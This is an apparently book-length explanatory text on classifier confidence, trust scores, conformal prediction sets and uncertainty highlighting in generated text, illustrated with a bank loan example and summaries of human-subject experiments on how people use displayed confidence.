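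Recalibration can also increase calibration error when the data change. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016 on ordinary photographs. With EVA, another newer model they tested, every recalibration method increased the error on heavily distorted photographs. Distortion reduces accuracy more than confidence, which brings an underconfident model closer to calibration. If recalibration has already raised the model's confidence, the same distortion makes it overconfident.

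### How the trust score works

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed the trust score as a way to rank a classifier's predictions by how reliable they are. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each training case, find the radius of the smallest ball around it that contains k cases of the same class, counting the case itself.
2. In each class, discard the fraction α of cases with the largest radius, because these lie where the class is sparsest.
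3. For the new case, measure the distance to the nearest remaining case of the predicted class and the distance to the nearest remaining case of any other class.
4. Divide the distance to the other class by the distance to the predicted class.

The filtering prevents a single odd or mislabelled case from determining the score. Suppose a class consists of the points 1, 2, 3 and 10 from the MMD-critic example, with k = 2 and α = 0.25. The radius is 1 for the first three points and 7 for the last, so the method discards the point 10. MMD-critic would show that point to users as a criticism. Jiang and colleagues kept k at 10 and chose α by testing several values on the training data.

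The bank's file is too small to filter. On the scales used for the nearest-neighbour comparison, the two applicants' scores are:

| Applicant | Nearest approved case | Nearest refused case | Trust score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | C, at 1.41 | A, at 0.50 | 2.8 | 0.73 |
| Q | D, at 6.71 | B, at 7.21 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The trust score shows a difference between applicants P and Q that the classifier's confidence doesn't show. P is almost three times as close to a refused case as to an approved one, which supports the refusal. Q is slightly closer to an approved case than to a refused one, so its score is below 1, which casts some doubt on the refusal.

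But the ratio does not show how far Q is from all the past applicants. A third applicant, with an income of 43 and a debt of 12.5, would also be refused and would have a trust score of 0.91, almost the same as Q's. This applicant's score is low because the applicant is between two groups that the bank knows well, less than 1 away from both A and C. Q's score is close to 1 because Q is so far from all the past cases that they are about equally distant, which brings the ratio close to 1 whatever their classes. A display that gave only the ratio would make these two applicants look alike.

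The score, like Q's nearest case, depends on how the bank scales debt. Dividing debt by 4 instead of 5 would raise Q's score to 1.03 and remove the doubt. Jiang and colleagues suggest showing trust scores directly to users. Because the scores aren't probabilities, an officer who sees a 2.8 would need to know how often past predictions with similar scores were right.

### What the theorem guarantees

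The Bayes-optimal classifier always chooses the most probable class given the available features, so no classifier that uses the same features can be right more often. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough training data, a classifier very probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal one if the trust score is far enough above 1, and very probably disagrees if the score is far enough below 1. The required distance from 1 depends on how cleanly the classes separate and how much data there is.

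A prediction can match that of the best possible classifier and still be wrong. Suppose 40% of people with P's income and debt would repay a loan. The Bayes-optimal classifier would predict that none of them would repay, and it would be wrong for 40% of them. Even in a file large enough for the theorem to apply, a score of 2.8 would show only that refusal was the better guess from these two features. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns unreasonable decisions rather than misclassifications.

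The theorem also assumes that a case clearly closer to one class is more likely to belong to it, which is much of what the bank would like to know. This assumption has to hold everywhere, including around Q, where the bank has no cases to check it against.

### Tests of the trust score

Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score on five benchmark datasets with relatively few features, using a neural network, a random forest and logistic regression (the type of model in the loan example). They ranked the test cases by trust score and by the classifier's confidence, then calculated how often the classifier was right about the highest-ranked cases and wrong about the lowest-ranked ones. The trust score did better on both measures. Its advantage shrank as they trained a neural network for longer and the network became more accurate.

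The results on images were much weaker. The score gave little or no improvement on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the researchers call the outcome "essentially a negative result". Using embeddings from different layers of the network made little difference.

Independent tests have since confirmed that confidence is hard to beat on images. Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores on six sets of medical images, and none was consistently better than plain confidence. The trust score did well on some sets but was clearly worse than confidence on microscope images of kidney cells and chest X-rays for pneumonia. The classes in these two sets were less well separated in the embeddings, so distances were a weaker guide to an image's class. In a large comparison, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices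 for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) found plain confidence the best method overall.

Confidence outperformed the other scores, but it still isn't a good safeguard. Bernhardt and colleagues set each score's threshold so that doctors would have to review 20% of the correct predictions. Even then, a large share of the errors went undetected on most of the datasets.

### Combining distances with confidence

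The trust score uses a fixed formula that ignores the classifier's probabilities. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces NeighborAgg, which replaces the formula with a small neural network. For each class, NeighborAgg finds the K training cases nearest to the new case and converts each distance d into a similarity, e^−d. The network takes these similarities and the classifier's probabilities as input. The researchers train it on separate labelled cases to estimate the probability of each class, and its estimate for the predicted class is the reliability score.

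With K = 1, P's similarities are 0.61 to the nearest refused case and 0.24 to the nearest approved one. Q's are 0.0007 and 0.0012. NeighborAgg therefore keeps information that the ratio loses, namely that Q isn't similar to either case. This wouldn't necessarily produce a warning, because the score for Q would then depend almost entirely on the classifier's own probabilities.

The table gives the AUC for some of the datasets that Xiong and colleagues tested.

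| Data and classifier | Confidence | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, logistic regression | 85.3% | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| Letters, random forest | 93.9% | 91.0% | 96.5% |
| Credit card default, logistic regression | 65.2% | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| Credit card default, random forest | 68.9% | 59.7% | 69.3% |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 90.5% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10, neural network | 83.7% | 87.0% | 87.5% |

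These results complicate the claim that the trust score works well on data with few features. In Xiong and colleagues' main comparison, which covers three tabular datasets and three kinds of classifier, the trust score beat confidence in only three of the nine combinations. It did worse than confidence with every classifier on credit card default, the dataset most like the bank's. NeighborAgg beat both scores in all nine combinations, but on credit card default with a random forest it beat confidence by less than half a percentage point. Perhaps the available features don't predict default well.

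More recent methods also use distances, with mixed results. *TRUST* (2025), a different method despite its similar name, first adjusts each case to reduce the effect of noise in the classifier's weights. It then uses the angle between the case and the nearest mode, a point where the data are most concentrated. Using one distance avoids the problem with the ratio, but an angle doesn't show how far out a case lies in a given direction. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) studies models that classify images by comparing them with written descriptions. Adding a measure of similarity between images to the model's confidence made errors considerably easier to detect.

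In contrast, Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, found that adding distance and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread) to confidence made the score worse. The test used CIFAR-10 and a network that classified 92.9% of the pictures correctly. Confidence alone had an AUC of 92.3%, the distance to the average embedding of the predicted class had 82.2%, and the combination of all three had 88.1%. Gogulapati fitted the combination to 1,000 images, of which the network had misclassified 76, so there were few errors to learn from. The experiment covered a single training run and tested neither the trust score nor the set of neighbours that NeighborAgg uses.

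### How to build a prediction set

A classifier can also express doubt by returning more than one class. A prediction set is a list of classes built to contain the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Conformal prediction, the usual way to build such sets, works with any classifier. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, begin with a version that needs only the classifier's probabilities and some labelled cases it hasn't seen. With 99 such cases and an error rate of 10%, the steps are:

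1. For each of the 99 cases, compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, for n cases and an error rate of α, the position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new case, compute the same score for every possible class, and include each class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

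If the threshold were 0.75, the set would include every class with a probability of at least 0.25. P's and Q's sets would both contain "refuse" (0.73) and "approve" (0.27), so the officer would learn only that both decisions remain possible. If the threshold were 0.6, both sets would contain only "refuse". P and Q get the same set at every threshold, because these sets depend only on the probabilities, which are the same for both applicants.

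The method works because the new case is drawn from the same source as the earlier ones. Its score for the true class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 earlier scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This is true even if the classifier is poor. If the scores were random noise, the sets would still contain the true class 90% of the time, but they would be random selections of classes and therefore useless. With a better score, the sets are small for easy cases and large for hard ones.

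*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that the labelled cases and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A bank would find this condition hard to meet because it knows the outcomes only of the loans it made. P and Q were refused, so the 90% doesn't apply to them. The missing outcomes would also affect any attempt to calibrate the bank's confidence in its refusals.

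### A guarantee that holds on average

Even with suitable data, the 90% is an average over cases. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, imagine a disease that is easy to diagnose in 90% of patients and difficult in the other 10%. If the sets always contained the right diagnosis for the easy patients and never for the difficult ones, they would meet the guarantee but fail the patients for whom a doctor most needs help. No method can usefully guarantee 90% for each individual case without assumptions about the data.

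Kaur and colleagues found that ordinary prediction sets miss the true class most often when the classifier is confident and wrong. Their method therefore lets the threshold vary with both the confidence and the trust score, so that suspicious cases can have larger sets. They grouped cases by these two scores and measured how far the share of sets containing the true class was from 90% in each group. On ImageNet, the average difference fell from 6.4 to 4.4 percentage points, but the average set grew from 4.3 classes to 22.4. On a dataset of place photographs in which some classes were rare, the difference fell from 5.6 points to 1.7, and the average set shrank from 43.5 classes to 37.1.

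These sets may be too large to help anyone make a decision. Kaur and colleagues also tested their method on photographs of 114 skin conditions, where it raised the rate for the worst-served skin type from 86% to 87%. Its sets contained 30 conditions on average, compared with 27 for the standard sets, and a dermatologist would probably gain little from a list that long.

### Noise, unfamiliar cases and model error

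A prediction can be unreliable for reasons that call for different responses. Noise means the features don't determine the answer. For example, two applicants can have the same income and debt but differ in whether they repay because of something the bank doesn't record. More past cases wouldn't remove this uncertainty, but another feature might. An unfamiliar case, such as Q, is unlike the training data, and adding data from similar cases would help. Model error means the classifier has learned a poor rule although the data could have supported a better one.

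| Problem | Confidence | Trust score | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Low, if the model has learned how mixed the outcomes are | Erratic, since the nearest case of either class may be closer by chance | Several classes, if the model's probabilities reflect the noise |
| Unfamiliar case | Can be very high | Close to 1 if the case is far from all the data | Can contain a single, wrong class |
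| Model error | Can be high | Below 1, if nearby cases contradict the prediction | Can omit the true class, as long as the average holds |

Confidence is most useful for identifying cases where the outcome itself is noisy. Rabanser and Papernot found that accuracy was lower on images whose labels people disagreed about, even among the classifier's most confident predictions. No score can remove such errors, but a model that has learned how mixed the outcomes are can give these cases lower confidence.

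The trust score is better suited to detecting model error. If a faulty classifier refused a new applicant with the same figures as D, whom the bank approved, the trust score would be 0 however confident the classifier was. The score can detect such errors only if the past labels are right. If the bank's staff had wrongly turned down a whole group of applicants, a classifier that repeated their mistake would get high trust scores for those refusals.

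None of the three signals is a dependable warning of an unfamiliar case. Someone with Q's income and a debt of 80 would be even less like the past cases than Q, but the loan classifier would refuse them with a confidence of 0.9999. This model's confidence grows with distance from the decision boundary, whether or not any data are nearby. Neural networks can behave the same way. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites research that attributes their overconfidence far from the training data to ReLU, a simple function used in most of them.

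The distance to the nearest past case is a more direct warning. It is 0.5 for P and 6.7 for Q. But a measure of unfamiliarity is a poor substitute for confidence for finding errors on ordinary cases. In the study of vision-language models, several scores designed to detect unfamiliar images were worse than plain confidence at finding misclassified images.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends two scores, one for unfamiliar inputs and one for likely errors on familiar ones. In the paper's experiments, this made classifiers substantially more reliable than a single score did. The bank could send an officer every application whose distance from its nearest past case exceeds 3, and rank the rest by confidence. Q would go to the officer at once, while P would go to her only if she had time to review refusals made with a confidence of 0.73.

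## Experiments on how people respond to displayed confidence

A loan officer may accept the classifier's refusal of P more readily if it is shown with a confidence of 0.73 rather than 0.55. This helps the bank only if her decisions improve. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) measured both effects with 72 online recruits.

Participants predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000. Each profile listed eight features and showed, for each one, how many in ten people with the same value earned that much. After 20 practice cases, participants judged 40 more. For each of these, they made their own prediction, saw information from a model, and then chose between their own prediction and the model's. Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, worded as how many times in ten it was right about similar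 people. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so low-confidence cases were more common than usual. The model was right on 75% of the cases, and participants alone on 65%.

When participants saw the model's confidence scores, they used its predictions clearly more often if its confidence was above 80%. Without the scores, they used the predictions about equally often at every confidence level. The scores had the same effect when participants couldn't see the prediction and had to decide whether to hand the case to the model. With the scores, participants' reliance on the model therefore matched its reliability more closely, but their final decisions were not detectably more accurate.

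### When the person and the model find the same cases hard

The likely reason is that the cases where the model had low confidence were also hard for people, whose own judgment on them was no better than the model's. When the model had high confidence, participants had usually reached the same answer already, so trusting it more changed few decisions.

The invented figures below illustrate how much this matters. They give the number of correct decisions that a classifier and two loan officers would each make alone.

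| | 100 cases with high confidence | 100 cases with low confidence | All 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Officer who finds the same cases hard | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Officer with different knowledge | 55 | 75 | 130 |

Both officers are right 65% of the time on their own. Suppose they use the confidence as its designers intended, following the classifier when it is confident and deciding the other cases themselves. The officer who finds the same cases hard as the classifier does makes 90 + 50 = 140 correct decisions, ten fewer than the classifier alone. The officer with different knowledge makes 90 + 75 = 165.

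Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to give some participants an advantage of this kind. Half of the participants worked with a model that they knew lacked marital status, the most important feature. Knowing this had no significant effect on how often they used the model, which was reasonable because the model was almost as accurate without that feature. Extra knowledge is useful if it settles cases that the classifier gets wrong, as the officer's knowledge of Q's house sale might.

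### Whether explanations add anything to confidence

In a follow-up with nine people, the same researchers replaced the confidence score with a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. Participants' reliance on the model no longer varied with its confidence. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, but a much larger experiment also found little benefit from explanations.

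Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that earlier studies often credited explanations with improving decisions when the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that persuaded people to defer to it would have improved their decisions. In the studies they list, the AI alone always did better than people with its help. The gap was small in the census experiment, but even there people with the AI's help were 73% accurate, compared with 75% for the AI alone.

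The study used cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. It included 1,626 people and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering reasoning questions from the law school entrance exam. Every group with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. All of these groups did better than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, accuracy was 82% for people alone, 84% for the AI, 89% for people who saw the recommendation and confidence, and 88% for people who also saw an explanation of the predicted class. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

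On beer reviews and exam questions, explaining the predicted answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, opposite effects that don't show in the averages. Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent the drop by explaining the two leading answers when the AI was unsure and only the predicted one when it was confident. Participants then agreed less often with predictions the AI was unsure about, but their accuracy didn't rise, perhaps because they still couldn't tell which of those predictions were wrong. Explanations written by a person worked no better than automatic ones, although on beer reviews 70% of people who saw the human-written ones called the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

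Because no group saw a recommendation without a confidence score, the experiment can't show how much the confidence itself contributed.

Results from 2026 are similar but more compatible with the idea that good explanations can help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after they saw the AI's prediction and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, yet the explanation made them more confident in their answers. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so most would probably have done better by following it. The more confident they were before seeing the AI's prediction, the less likely they were to switch to it when it differed from their own answer.

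*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that the AI's confidence didn't strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Such evidence may give people something to check, which a confidence score doesn't.

### Prediction sets

A prediction set can show the officer alternatives to the predicted class, which a confidence score does not. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether such sets help. They registered the trial's main analysis in advance. Each of the 450 participants either identified an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion expressed in an online comment, or decided what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to, such as a company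 or an athlete.

One group had no help, another saw the model's three most probable classes, and a third saw a prediction set. The three-class lists and the prediction sets contained the true class about equally often, but the sets varied in size and were smaller on average. The table gives the accuracy gains in standard deviations.

| Task | Model's accuracy alone | Average set size | Gain over no help | Gain over three classes |
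|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six gains were statistically significant. On emotions, for example, people were right 59.1% of the time with prediction sets and 55.4% with three classes. But the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, so people were less accurate than the model alone. The same was true for names. People with prediction sets were more accurate than the model alone only on the object task.

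The sets didn't consistently save time. People were faster with them on names, but the differences on the other two tasks were not significant.

Sets helped most when they contained a single class. Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with the same model but larger sets, which averaged 2.77 classes instead of 2.49, and people's accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on sets of any given size, but fewer sets contained only one class.

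The trial had no group that saw a single prediction with its confidence. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, with 600 people who labelled photographs from 1,000 possible classes. Some photographs had heavy blur, snow or frost added. The table gives the estimated accuracy with each display, where "easy" and "hard" describe how well the model did.

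| Photographs | Average set size | One class with confidence | Ten classes with confidence | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, undistorted, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Easy, distorted | 5 to 28 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, distorted, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, distorted, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On easy photographs, a single prediction was at least as useful as a set, which gave people wrong answers to choose from. On hard, distorted photographs, sets were better than the other two displays. But when the sets averaged 91 classes, people with no help were right 52.2% of the time, slightly more often than people with sets. The single prediction was nearly always wrong on these photographs and lowered people's accuracy.

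The advantage on distorted photographs may not carry over to other unfamiliar cases. The prediction sets for the hard, distorted photographs in this experiment contained the true class 90% of the time, but the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to unfamiliar cases. Participants didn't seem to notice the benefit, as they were willing to pay about the same for each display.

### Equal guarantees and unequal help

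Prediction sets can be adjusted for fairness so that they contain the true class equally often for men and women. In a later trial with 600 people, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, found that this adjustment can make the sets' help less equal between groups. In one task, participants identified emotions in recordings of actors. Ordinary prediction sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% for female voices and 36% for male voices. Sets adjusted to contain the true emotion 90% of the time for each gender raised the odds by 43% for female voices and 12% for male voices.

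The adjustment gives larger sets to the group that the model finds harder, and people benefit less from larger sets. The researchers recommend making set sizes similar across groups instead. Many of the effects on individual groups were not statistically significant, but the adjusted sets helped the groups least equally in all three of the trial's tasks.

Prediction sets are less useful when there are only two classes, because a set that contains both doesn't show which one the classifier scored higher. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* notes that the best way to use a set isn't well defined.

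### Misleading confidence scores

These experiments mostly used confidence that matched the model's accuracy, at least on ordinary cases. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied the displayed confidence. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed which of three cities a photograph came from, saw an AI's suggestion, and gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average displayed confidence differed.

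| Average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Participants who noticed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 | 28.6% |
| 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 | no mismatch |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 | 26.2% |

The displayed confidence score strongly affected how often people took the AI's advice, even though the AI's accuracy never changed. People accepted more wrong suggestions when the scores were too high and rejected more right ones when the scores were too low. Both errors in the scores roughly halved the benefit of having the AI, but people's trust ratings barely differed between groups.

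In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters then recognised the problem. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions from the overconfident AI, but they also began to distrust its predictions in general and rejected more correct ones, so their decisions didn't improve overall. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly reports that hedged wording made people less likely to accept answers but no more accurate.

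*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 study in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. This could happen when people would otherwise follow a good model too rarely, but a bank that exaggerated its classifier's confidence would be misleading its own officers.

### Learning to correct the score

People can learn to correct a misleading score if they find out after each decision whether the AI was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots. An AI named the most common colour and gave its confidence, and participants judged whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so only the AI's confidence could help participants judge its answer. The AI was right half the time, and participants received feedback after each of 50 trials.

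| Confidence scores | Accuracy in the first ten trials | Accuracy in the last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

One group saw reversed confidence scores, so low confidence meant that the AI was probably right. In the last 20 trials, 44% of this group were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with under 15% of each other group.

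Li and Steyvers model a person's belief v that the AI is right, given a displayed confidence c, as

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is their sensitivity to its confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the score at face value. Participants started with an average b of 0.60 and an average w of 0.69, which would turn P's 0.73 into a belief of 78%. After each trial, b changes by a learning rate times the error, which is 1 − v if the AI was right and −v if it was wrong. w changes by its own learning rate times the error times log(c / (1 − c)). With learning rates of 0.1, one wrong prediction at 0.73 lowers b to 0.52 and w to 0.61, and the belief in the next such prediction falls to 76%. To interpret reversed scores correctly, a person needs a negative w, but many participants only got it close to zero.

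This experiment made learning easier than it would be at a bank. The scores separated correct from incorrect predictions so well that an ideal user would have been right 97% of the time. Users also got immediate feedback on every decision, which a bank can't provide.

### Explaining the confidence

An officer could also ask why the classifier's confidence is 0.73 rather than lower. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, answer such questions by describing a small change to the input that would alter the confidence but not the predicted class. If P's income had been 45 instead of 40, the classifier would still have refused P, but with a confidence of 0.62.

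The study compared a table with a graph. The table listed alternatives beside the original case. For a service worker whom the model expected to earn less than $50,000, it showed that the confidence score would fall from 57.8% to 42.1% if the worker had a skilled occupation, and to 30.1% if the worker were a manager. The graph showed how confidence changes as one feature varies.

The 180 participants worked with either census data on incomes or a company's records of which employees left. Within each task, 30 people saw tables, 30 saw graphs and 30 had no explanation. Everyone answered ten questions about which of three people the model would be most confident about, gaining a point for a right answer and losing two for a wrong one. Tables and graphs both improved these scores and raised trust ratings on both tasks. They didn't differ significantly in understanding. Graphs received higher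 ratings than tables for trust and satisfaction on incomes, but the difference wasn't significant on employee records.

The improvement in understanding is less impressive than it seems, because people without explanations never saw a confidence score and had to guess what affected it. People with explanations could often find the answer in the table or graph, and their comments suggest that many did this instead of learning a general rule. One table showed that lower daily pay made the model more confident that an employee would leave. Asked about three employees with daily rates of 200, 201 and 247, a participant chose 247 because it was closest to the 400 in the example. Graphs made trends easier to see, but some people wouldn't extend the trends beyond the values shown.

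Le and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations improved decisions. More recent results in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* give little reason to expect a large effect on reliance. Participants were similarly confident in their decisions, and reported relying on the AI to a similar extent, whether they saw an explanation of its uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation.

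Counterfactuals about confidence don't distinguish P from Q any better than the confidence itself does, because Q's refusal would also have had a confidence of 0.62 if income had been 5 higher.

### The trust score

The distance-based trust score does differ between P (2.8) and Q (0.93), but none of these experiments showed it to participants. Le and colleagues mention a related measure by van der Waa and colleagues (2020), which bases confidence on similar past cases. The experiment by Chen and her colleagues also used similar cases, but it showed participants the cases themselves rather than a ratio of distances.

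The ratio could easily mislead someone who is used to confidence scores. An officer might read Q's 0.93 as near certainty, but a trust score below 1 is a reason to doubt the refusal.

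## Marking uncertain words and steps in generated text

P's refusal is a single prediction, so one confidence score, 0.73, covers it. If the bank has a language model write a page about P's finances, the page may contain 30 statements, most of them right. With only one score for the page, the loan officer wouldn't know which statements to check. Uncertainty highlighting marks the parts of an output that have lower confidence scores, usually with a coloured background. These scores can come from the probability the model gave each word, or from the model's own written statements of confidence.

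### From token probabilities to a highlighted word

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it works as a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and it computes a probability for each one given the text so far. The software picks a token, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Every token in the finished text therefore has a probability that a display can use to mark uncertain words.

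Readers see words rather than tokens, so the display has to combine the probabilities. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, average the natural logarithms of the probabilities of a word's tokens and compute

uncertainty = 1 − e^(average logarithm)

Suppose a word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their logarithms are −0.105, −0.693 and −0.223, which average −0.341. Since e^−0.341 is 0.71, the word's uncertainty is 1 − 0.71, or 0.29. Multiplying the probabilities would give 0.36 and an uncertainty of 0.64, but long words would look uncertain merely because they have more tokens.

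Averaging can also hide uncertainty. If the model is equally likely to write either of two surnames, the first token of the one it writes might have a probability of 0.5 and the next two a probability of almost 1. The surname's averaged uncertainty would then be only 0.21.

### Doubt about facts and freedom of wording

When a word has a low probability, the model could easily have written another, but the alternatives may have meant the same thing. Suppose that after "The bank" the model gives "refused" a probability of 0.4, "declined" 0.35 and "rejected" 0.25. If it writes "refused", the word gets an uncertainty of 0.6, although all three words mean the same thing here. The next sentence might wrongly give P's debt as 25 instead of 15. If the model gave "25" a probability of 0.9, its uncertainty is only 0.1. An officer who checked only the darkest words would check "refused" and miss the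 wrong figure.

Some methods avoid this problem by generating the text several times and comparing the claims in each version, so that differences in wording don't count. These methods fail when the model makes the same mistake every time. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a way to score individual passages, warns that consistency-based uncertainty is lowest for these confident errors.

### Confidence that the model states

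A simpler approach is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 99 trivia questions and compared three scores. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a right answer has a higher score than a wrong one.

| Score | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
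| Confidence stated with the answer | 95.6% | 93.7% |
| Probability of being right, stated in a second request | 92.0% | 95.9% |
| Agreement with three new answers | 76.5% | 79.0% |

Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, but the percentages are imprecise because DeepSeek made only nine mistakes and Sonnet only eight. Agreement between the original answer and three new ones did worse because the models often repeated their mistakes. All three new answers matched the original for four of DeepSeek's mistakes and two of Sonnet's.

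The stated probability also depends on how it is requested. When the researchers reworded the second request, or asked for the probability of being wrong instead of right, the scores changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed 0.8, so a display that highlighted answers scoring below that threshold would have marked different ones.

Scores for separate statements in a longer text would be more useful to the officer. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek write five claims about each of 20 people and give a confidence for each claim. The average confidence was 0.92 for claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 for claims that it contradicted. Wikipedia contradicted only five claims, too few to show how large the difference usually is. But their average of 0.83 suggests that a display would need a high threshold to catch false claims.

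### Three levels of marking in medical answers

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether such marks help people. Their 192 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of written answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. They could also open the links in each answer or search the web. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty. The others saw one of these displays:

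- **Whole answer:** a red bar for the uncertainty that the model stated about its answer.
- **Steps:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty based on the model's own statement.
- **Words:** red shading from the token probabilities, with a slider that set how uncertain a word had to be before it was marked.

| Display | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct final answers |
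|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Marking words raised overall agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%, a statistically significant difference. Agreement rose by about six percentage points whether the model was right or wrong. Half of the answers were wrong, so the added agreement with wrong answers cancelled out the benefit of the added agreement with right ones. The many unshaded words may have reassured people, although some participants called the shading "visual noise".

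Marking steps didn't change agreement, but it reduced outside checking. Participants opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without any uncertainty display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere.

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of the questions and the model's overconfidence. The choice of questions may also have mattered, since the researchers balanced them for correctness and level of uncertainty. If high uncertainty was as common on right answers as on wrong ones, nobody could have used it to find the errors.

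Villavicencio and colleagues attribute these results to granularity, meaning how finely a display divides the text, but the displays differed in other ways. The word scores came from token probabilities and the others from the model's statements. The step display also rearranged the answer into a diagram of arguments, which might have reduced checking even without uncertainty scores. The researchers reply that each level needs its own method in practice, which is a fair reason to compare realistic designs, but the experiment can't show that granularity caused the differences. They also compared three displays with the baseline on ten outcomes per question, so one or two differences could have reached significance by chance.

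### Highlighting the code that programmers will change

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing which tokens to highlight in generated code, while keeping the display the same. The study gave 30 programmers three short tasks, each with a flawed solution written by OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens with a probability below 0.694, and one with highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit. To identify the likely edits, the researchers had earlier asked other programmers to correct the same solutions, and marked every token that at least four out of six had changed. Both methods highlighted about 200 characters in total.

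One task was to convert a number to base 7, and Codex's solution wrongly added a "0" to every result. The edit-based method highlighted only that "0", while the probability-based method highlighted correct words such as "if", "else" and "return", where the model could have organised the code differently. New variable names also tend to have low probabilities, since many names would work equally well.

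| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (limit 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
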